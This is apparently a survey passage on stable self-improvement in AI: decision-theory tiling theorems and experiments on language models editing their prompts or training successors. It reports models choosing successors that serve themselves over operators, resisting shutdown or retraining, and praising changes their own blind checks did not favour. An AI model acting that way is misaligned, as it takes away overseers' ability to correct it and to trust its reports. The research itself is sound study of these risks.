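Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a natural place to look for a positive result, since an updateless agent should have no need to bind its later self. Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem showing this and tried to prove one in "Understanding Trust", though they call their results mathematical sketches.

Their first theorem is about UDT 1.1, the corrected version of the theory, which picks a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes a fair world, where results depend only on outward behavior. The proof compares each policy that involves self-modification with one that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent's code alone. For example, if the first policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the second has it pretend to do so and then behave as the rewired robot would have. Because the world is fair, the two policies are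 worth the same, so no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

The paper acknowledges that this is unsatisfying. An agent that works out its response to every possible situation in one calculation never needs to trust the judgment of a later self. This violates the Vingean principle, and no real machine could do the calculation.

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, comes closer to real trust because the agent makes each choice while uncertain about its other choices. But the agent can settle for a smaller payoff, as in the choice between $10 and $20, which would give it a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. One theorem in the paper rules out this flaw by assuming that any policy at least as good overall also looks at least as good at every choice. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes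 its own decisions are good.

Their main theorem tries to derive the trust from what the agent knows about its own way of deciding. Suppose an agent is choosing what to do on Monday, and one option is to rewrite itself so that it is forced to take a particular action on Tuesday. The theorem makes five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for this agent |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | The rewrite fixes the agent's response to one other situation, and can't force it to rewrite itself again. |
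| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing the Tuesday action is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then taking it anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whichever Tuesday action belongs to the best plan" as from the best plan it could spell out. |
| Action Coordination | The Tuesday action that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best plan for both days. |
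| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent knows it will follow UDT 1.0 on Tuesday, though not which action that will produce. |

The proof uses these assumptions in order. By fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as some plan for both days that involves no rewriting on Monday, so it can't be worth more than the best such plan. By the third assumption, the agent expects at least as much if it leaves Tuesday's action as the one in the best plan. By the fourth, this is the action that will look best on Tuesday, and by the fifth, it is the action the agent already expects to take. So the rewrite is worth no more than leaving Tuesday's action unchanged.

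The proof relies mostly on the third assumption. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They concede that it is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", since the agent needn't predict its later action but must either value it as accurately as if it had, or overestimate it.

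A realistic agent could fail to meet this condition. Suppose it has studied one chess move and thinks the move gives it a 60% chance of winning. It also knows that it sometimes miscalculates under pressure, so it expects only a 57% chance from whatever move it will choose at the board. It would rather force itself to play the move it has studied, much as people write themselves instructions before a stressful day. The theorem covers only agents that never have this reason to distrust themselves.

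All three theorems conclude that the agent "does not strictly prefer" to modify itself. Like the same paper's definition of trust, this allows ties, so the result is weaker than stability in Arbital's sense. Ties are common here because the fairness assumption makes a rewrite exactly as good as behaving the same way without it. An agent that resolves such a tie in favor of the rewrite loses nothing by its own standard, but it might replace its reasoning with a fixed list of responses and so stop being an updateless agent. Designers who care about how an agent reasons, as well as how much utility it expects, would need a stronger result.

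*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated manuscript that cites work from September 2025, tries to relax the third assumption. It lets the agent undervalue its later choice by some amount, such as three percentage points, and shows that the agent then prefers a rewrite by at most the same amount. The manuscript then considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns what each combination of actions is worth. Under further conditions, this agent's average error shrinks toward zero.

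Those conditions are demanding. In one version, the agent's action in one situation must carry no information about its action in the other, and one action in the first situation must be best whatever happens in the second. Another version drops these requirements but has the agent try every combination of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent does not have to try rewriting itself, because the fairness assumption lets it learn the value of a rewrite by behaving the same way without it.

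An average over infinitely many rounds is still a weak guarantee here, because it can go to zero even if the agent occasionally prefers to rewrite itself, and a single irreversible rewrite could remove a safeguard. The manuscript also keeps the assumption that each rewrite affects only one response. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax this assumption but not eliminate it for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in a finite time.

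### The programme after MIRI

Demski continued this work when he left MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he describes tiling as his main research programme. In late 2024, he knew of nobody else from the earlier effort who was still working on it. He took on four mentees in the spring of 2025. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-wrote "Understanding Trust" with him. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, the group continued to meet weekly after the project ended.

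A second paper, "Communication & Trust", began with Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that the theorems would improve if separate instances of a UDT agent could communicate. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describe how he worked out the details with help from Claude 4, an AI model from Anthropic. He started from an informal proof that turned out to be wrong and threw away several drafts.

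The largest open problem concerns an updateless agent's initial beliefs. UDT ranks policies using the agent's prior, which is reasonable if the prior is sensible. But a real machine also starts with guesses about mathematics it hasn't yet worked out, and these can be almost arbitrary. If the machine stuck to commitments based on those guesses, it would ignore everything it later learned by thinking.

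Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they want instead with a variant of the counterfactual mugging, the puzzle in which a predictor asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails to agents that would have paid. In the variant, the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent does best to learn from them and pay only if it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11, where the expected loss equals the expected gain. But if the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent does best to ignore the ones it saw and pay. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, using them whenever the predictor would also take them into account. They have some conjectures about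 how to build such an agent, but no theorem.

In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski calls the need for a prior "a real cost of UDT". Causal decision theory needs only the agent's present beliefs and options, but an updateless agent also needs a starting point from which to judge its policies. He thinks this drawback is serious where the agent's basic concepts change over time, a case he considers important for trust between humans and AI systems. When he wrote the essay, he was collecting ideas for his next tiling theorem and struggling to settle on an achievable step.

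## Arguments and experiments on real AI systems

The search for tiling theorems is based on the assumption that people need a theory of stable self-improvement before machines start improving themselves. Paul Christiano, whose work on self-referential probabilities contributed to that search, doubts this. In his Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that an AI that reasons about as well as a person would handle self-improvement correctly by itself. He would rather put the effort into other parts of AI safety.

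### Leaving the problem to the AI

Christiano imagines an agent that shares its makers' values and estimates every quantity as well as they do. When it considers building a successor, one of the quantities it must estimate is how good the world would be with that successor in it. Its estimate may be wrong, but not in a predictable direction, so it will judge successors about as well as its makers would. Such an agent doesn't need an axiom that its own reasoning is sound, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle. Christiano thinks people have no such axiom either, and trust their own judgment to the extent that it has worked before.

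One reply is that small risks add up over many changes. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the goal has about a 90% chance of surviving ten rewrites, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving a thousand. An AI that understood this might refuse all risky changes and fall behind less careful competitors.

Christiano answers that only a few changes matter. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or more than 13, and by then the AI has outgrown whatever its designers prepared for it. It can also save up small changes and install them together. If it waits until they add up to 30%, it meanwhile works at no less than 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had. The changes in such a package tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate risks overstates the danger. He worries most about a narrow kind of fault, which leaves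 the program working almost as intended but changes what it aims at. He thinks ordinary testing can give fairly high confidence that a new version has no such faults, especially if the old version watches it at work.

But the figure of ten measures how soon the designers' preparations become outdated. The goal also has to survive every later rewrite, and Christiano can leave those rewrites to the more capable system only if its values survived the first ten.

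Christiano's argument depends mostly on his assumption that the agent shares its operators' values. That assumption rules out the conflict Demski worried about, in which operators have to fight an AI that would remove its safeguards if it could.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption for AI systems produced by training in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a trained system to have a tangle of drives, unlike a paperclip machine with its single goal, and to find that it prefers to be different when it examines itself. It would use its present preferences to decide which drives to keep, and nothing makes those preferences match its makers'.

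One example is curiosity, a rough substitute for calculating what information is worth. An AI that was curious but not fond of its curiosity might replace it with the calculation once it was smart enough. A companion page, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, warns that any early progress in giving an AI humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon" if the AI reflected on its goals and preferred others.

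Yudkowsky and Soares grant that today's systems can't yet rework themselves this way, since they understand their own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no better than people understand their own neurons. The two argue mostly by analogy with human psychology and evolution, so their argument doesn't settle what trained models do when they examine their own preferences.

### When a model steps back from its task

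Lucassen and colleagues made the first direct attempt to test this on language models. They describe how a model that seems well aligned could lose its alignment by getting better at long tasks. An agent working on a long task has a stack of plans, with its broadest aims at the top and its next step at the bottom. When an approach fails, the agent has to drop the lower layers and plan again from a higher one.

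Under the proposed counterfactual priority change (CPC) criterion, the best time for an agent to step back is when rethinking some layer, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. If it steps back sooner, it only reproduces its old plan, and if it waits longer, it wastes work on a plan it will abandon.

The CPC criterion applies to all layers alike. By this criterion, a coding agent should reconsider a method that keeps failing. But it should also examine its aim of serving its operators if doing so would lead it to abandon that aim and therefore change its next step. The risk factors for this path to misalignment are that the agent uses something like the CPC criterion to decide when to step back, and that its high-level preferences would change if it examined them.

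To measure the first, Lucassen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solve quadratic equations by factoring, switching to the quadratic formula only if necessary. At regular points in each solution, they asked the model whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the criterion would start answering yes just before it switched. GPT-4's rate of yes answers rose clearly before the switch, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed almost the opposite of the ideal pattern.

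Lucassen and colleagues say they used only equations that don't factor, but two sample transcripts in their paper contain equations that do. In one of them, GPT-3.5-turbo has already found the correct roots, 3 and 13, and still recommends a different approach. This makes it less certain how often the models needed to switch.

They also tested planning with a gambling game, in which a model chose repeatedly among three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst. Among GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, no model consistently beat the others, and none reliably settled on the best lever.

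The test of preferences used Dominion, a card game in which players build up a deck. The researchers drew 50 random sets of six cards and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card in each pair they would rather have. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and someone could keep charging it a small fee to swap each card for one it prefers. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether the model wanted to keep it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

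Lucassen and colleagues conclude that both risk factors increased from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, but they compared only two models from one company, both long out of date by late 2026. The first result also depends on the wording of the question about changing approach. Several versions produced quite different answers, and because all of them passed the researchers' checks, the researchers picked one arbitrarily.

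The card game is also very different from alignment. A cycle is a flaw by the model's own standards because it lets others exploit the model, but a goal of obeying operators need not be. Lucassen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's smaller number of cycles could mean either that more capable models are approaching stable preferences that still let people correct them, or that they are on the way to resisting correction. No model in these experiments gave up an aligned goal after stepping back from a task.

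### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In later experiments, reported in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models edit their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted the draft or declared itself finished. In some of the 54 runs the model had no assigned goal, and in others Stroganov asked it to make itself happier or better.

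The values the models wrote down persisted. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, even in a GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101 versions. Other features were less persistent. When asked to make itself happier, GPT-4o had stopped describing itself as an AI by the tenth version, and in one run Grok-4 renamed itself Lumen.

This is weak evidence that the values are stable, because the models could change only their instructions. The same weights processed each prompt and generated the next, so the values may have persisted because they came from the weights, which the models couldn't edit. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) supports this possibility, finding that prompting was not enough to shift some values, including power and tradition, in small versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

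Stroganov's results bear more directly on Christiano's assumption that an agent can judge its successors accurately. For a sample of the changes that models had adopted to become better, Stroganov generated answers to the same test question under the old prompt and the new one. The model, running on the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which one came from its successor. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Stroganov left out Gemini-3 Pro because its base model was no longer available.

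| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop, out of 9 | New version better | Old version better | No consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o adopted 243 of the 252 prompts it drafted and described its changes as advances, but its earlier versions never consistently preferred the results. At one step it replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", and called the change a "remarkable evolution". GPT-5.1 did worse, since its earlier versions preferred their own answers more than twice as often as their successors'. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 72% of its drafts and had the best results, though most of the Claude models' wins came from their first prompt, which competed against no prompt.

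These models often approved successors that they did not prefer in a blind comparison. Christiano could fairly reply that his agent estimates as well as a person does, and that models from 2024 and 2025 don't. The sample of 76 comparisons is also small. But delegating the problem requires an agent that can both write and judge successors well, and the first skill evidently doesn't guarantee the second.

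### Models that configure a successor

AI systems already help build their successors. According to Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, models generate training data, evaluate intermediate versions and steer training runs. Their own study is a small example, since Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote the answers in their training data and its Fable 5.1 helped design the experiments and write the code. AI does not yet run the whole development cycle without people.

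Hao and Ho wanted to know what a model would do with control over a successor. They trained several versions of each of five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, the dialogues taught the model that "I" meant its weights, its running process, its goal, its preferences or the whole model family. The dialogues stated no wishes or intentions.

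Like models in earlier studies that resisted retraining, these versions became more likely to reject a change that would end whatever they had learned to identify with.

In the main scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor and will retire once that successor is in use. It can train the successor as its own continuation, as an agent that puts the old model's instructions above the operator's, or as an agent that follows the operator. The original models chose to have the successor follow the operator 96% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose continuation in 48%, 44% and 43% of answers, and chose the operator in only 41% to 46%. Those that identified with their weights or running process still chose the operator about 85% of the time. A successor could not continue the self they identified with, because it has different weights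 and runs as a different process.

Another scenario asked the original models whether their successor should keep their preferences or get different ones, with no option of following the operator. They chose to keep their own preferences in 98% of answers. The available options therefore strongly affect which preferences a model passes on. A designer could not infer from the 96% figure alone that these models have no tendency to reproduce their preferences.

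The results also suggest a route to self-preservation that differs from Omohundro's classic argument, because Hao and Ho's training only taught the models what they were. The version that identified with its goal accepted shutdown in 95% of answers if an identical system would take over, compared with 47% for the original models. It protected its goal rather than the particular machine, which is close to stability in Arbital's sense.

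These results come from multiple-choice answers to hypothetical situations. The models had no tools and no access to their own weights. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. The study records the models' answers about what they would pass on, and nobody has yet checked whether their actions would match.

### Whether an AI would refuse to improve itself

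A capable AI might also decline to build a successor. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI with different goals would threaten its maker, whether human or AI.

An AI could try to avoid this by training its successor on the same objective it was trained on, but Salib doubts that this would work. Suppose an AI was rewarded for making paperclips and came to value bending metal, because that was how it made them. It trains a successor on the same rewards, but the successor finds that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI sees this as a waste of metal. The first AI can't copy its actual goal into the successor either, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that no one knows how to interpret.

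Salib argues that an AI's behavior depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. In two of the six possible orders, it recognizes the danger first and waits until it can do both of the other things. In a third, it can improve itself first and recognizes the danger next, so it starts improving and then pauses until it has solved alignment. In the remaining three, it can align its successors before it recognizes the danger, so it has no reason to hesitate and improves itself as soon and as far as it can.

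Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognize the danger of self-improvement first, then become able to improve itself, and solve alignment last. Knowing how to build a successor seems to include understanding that it might have other goals, and building a capable, aligned system is harder than building one that is only capable. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

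Christiano also considered this kind of cautious AI, which sees that it should make no risky changes. Salib's argument is awkward for research on tiling, because a theory that let an AI trust its successors would also remove its reason to hold back, whatever its goals were. Salib would answer that if aligning a successor were easy enough for the AI to do early, people would probably have solved the problem too.

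The main objection came from readers of Salib's shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They pointed out that an AI can improve without putting a new agent in charge. It could learn more about the world, run on faster processors, train narrow tools, or make copies of itself and delete them after each task. It could also make changes gradually and keep backups.

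Salib replied that some of these steps carry risks as well. If an AI wants to maximize the metal that *it* bends, each copy will want the same for itself and become a competitor. A large increase in speed might change a system's priorities, and a system whose goals had drifted would not want anyone to restore the backup. He conceded that some improvements are less risky, but expected them to bring smaller gains.

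That concession considerably weakens the prediction of a plateau. Safe improvements could add up, and a somewhat more capable AI would be better able to work out how to make the riskier ones safely. Stroganov's models did not avoid small changes. They adopted at least one new prompt in every run, even when the instructions allowed them to stop immediately. The Claude models soon stopped, but their stated reason was a lack of evidence that further changes would help.

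It may also be hard to distinguish improving an agent from creating a new one. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes a design called Hyperagents, which puts an agent that does a task and an agent that edits it into a single program, so the program can also rewrite its own editing procedure. Salib's argument applies to such a system if its edits could change its goals. Otherwise, the system could keep improving without the conflict he describes.
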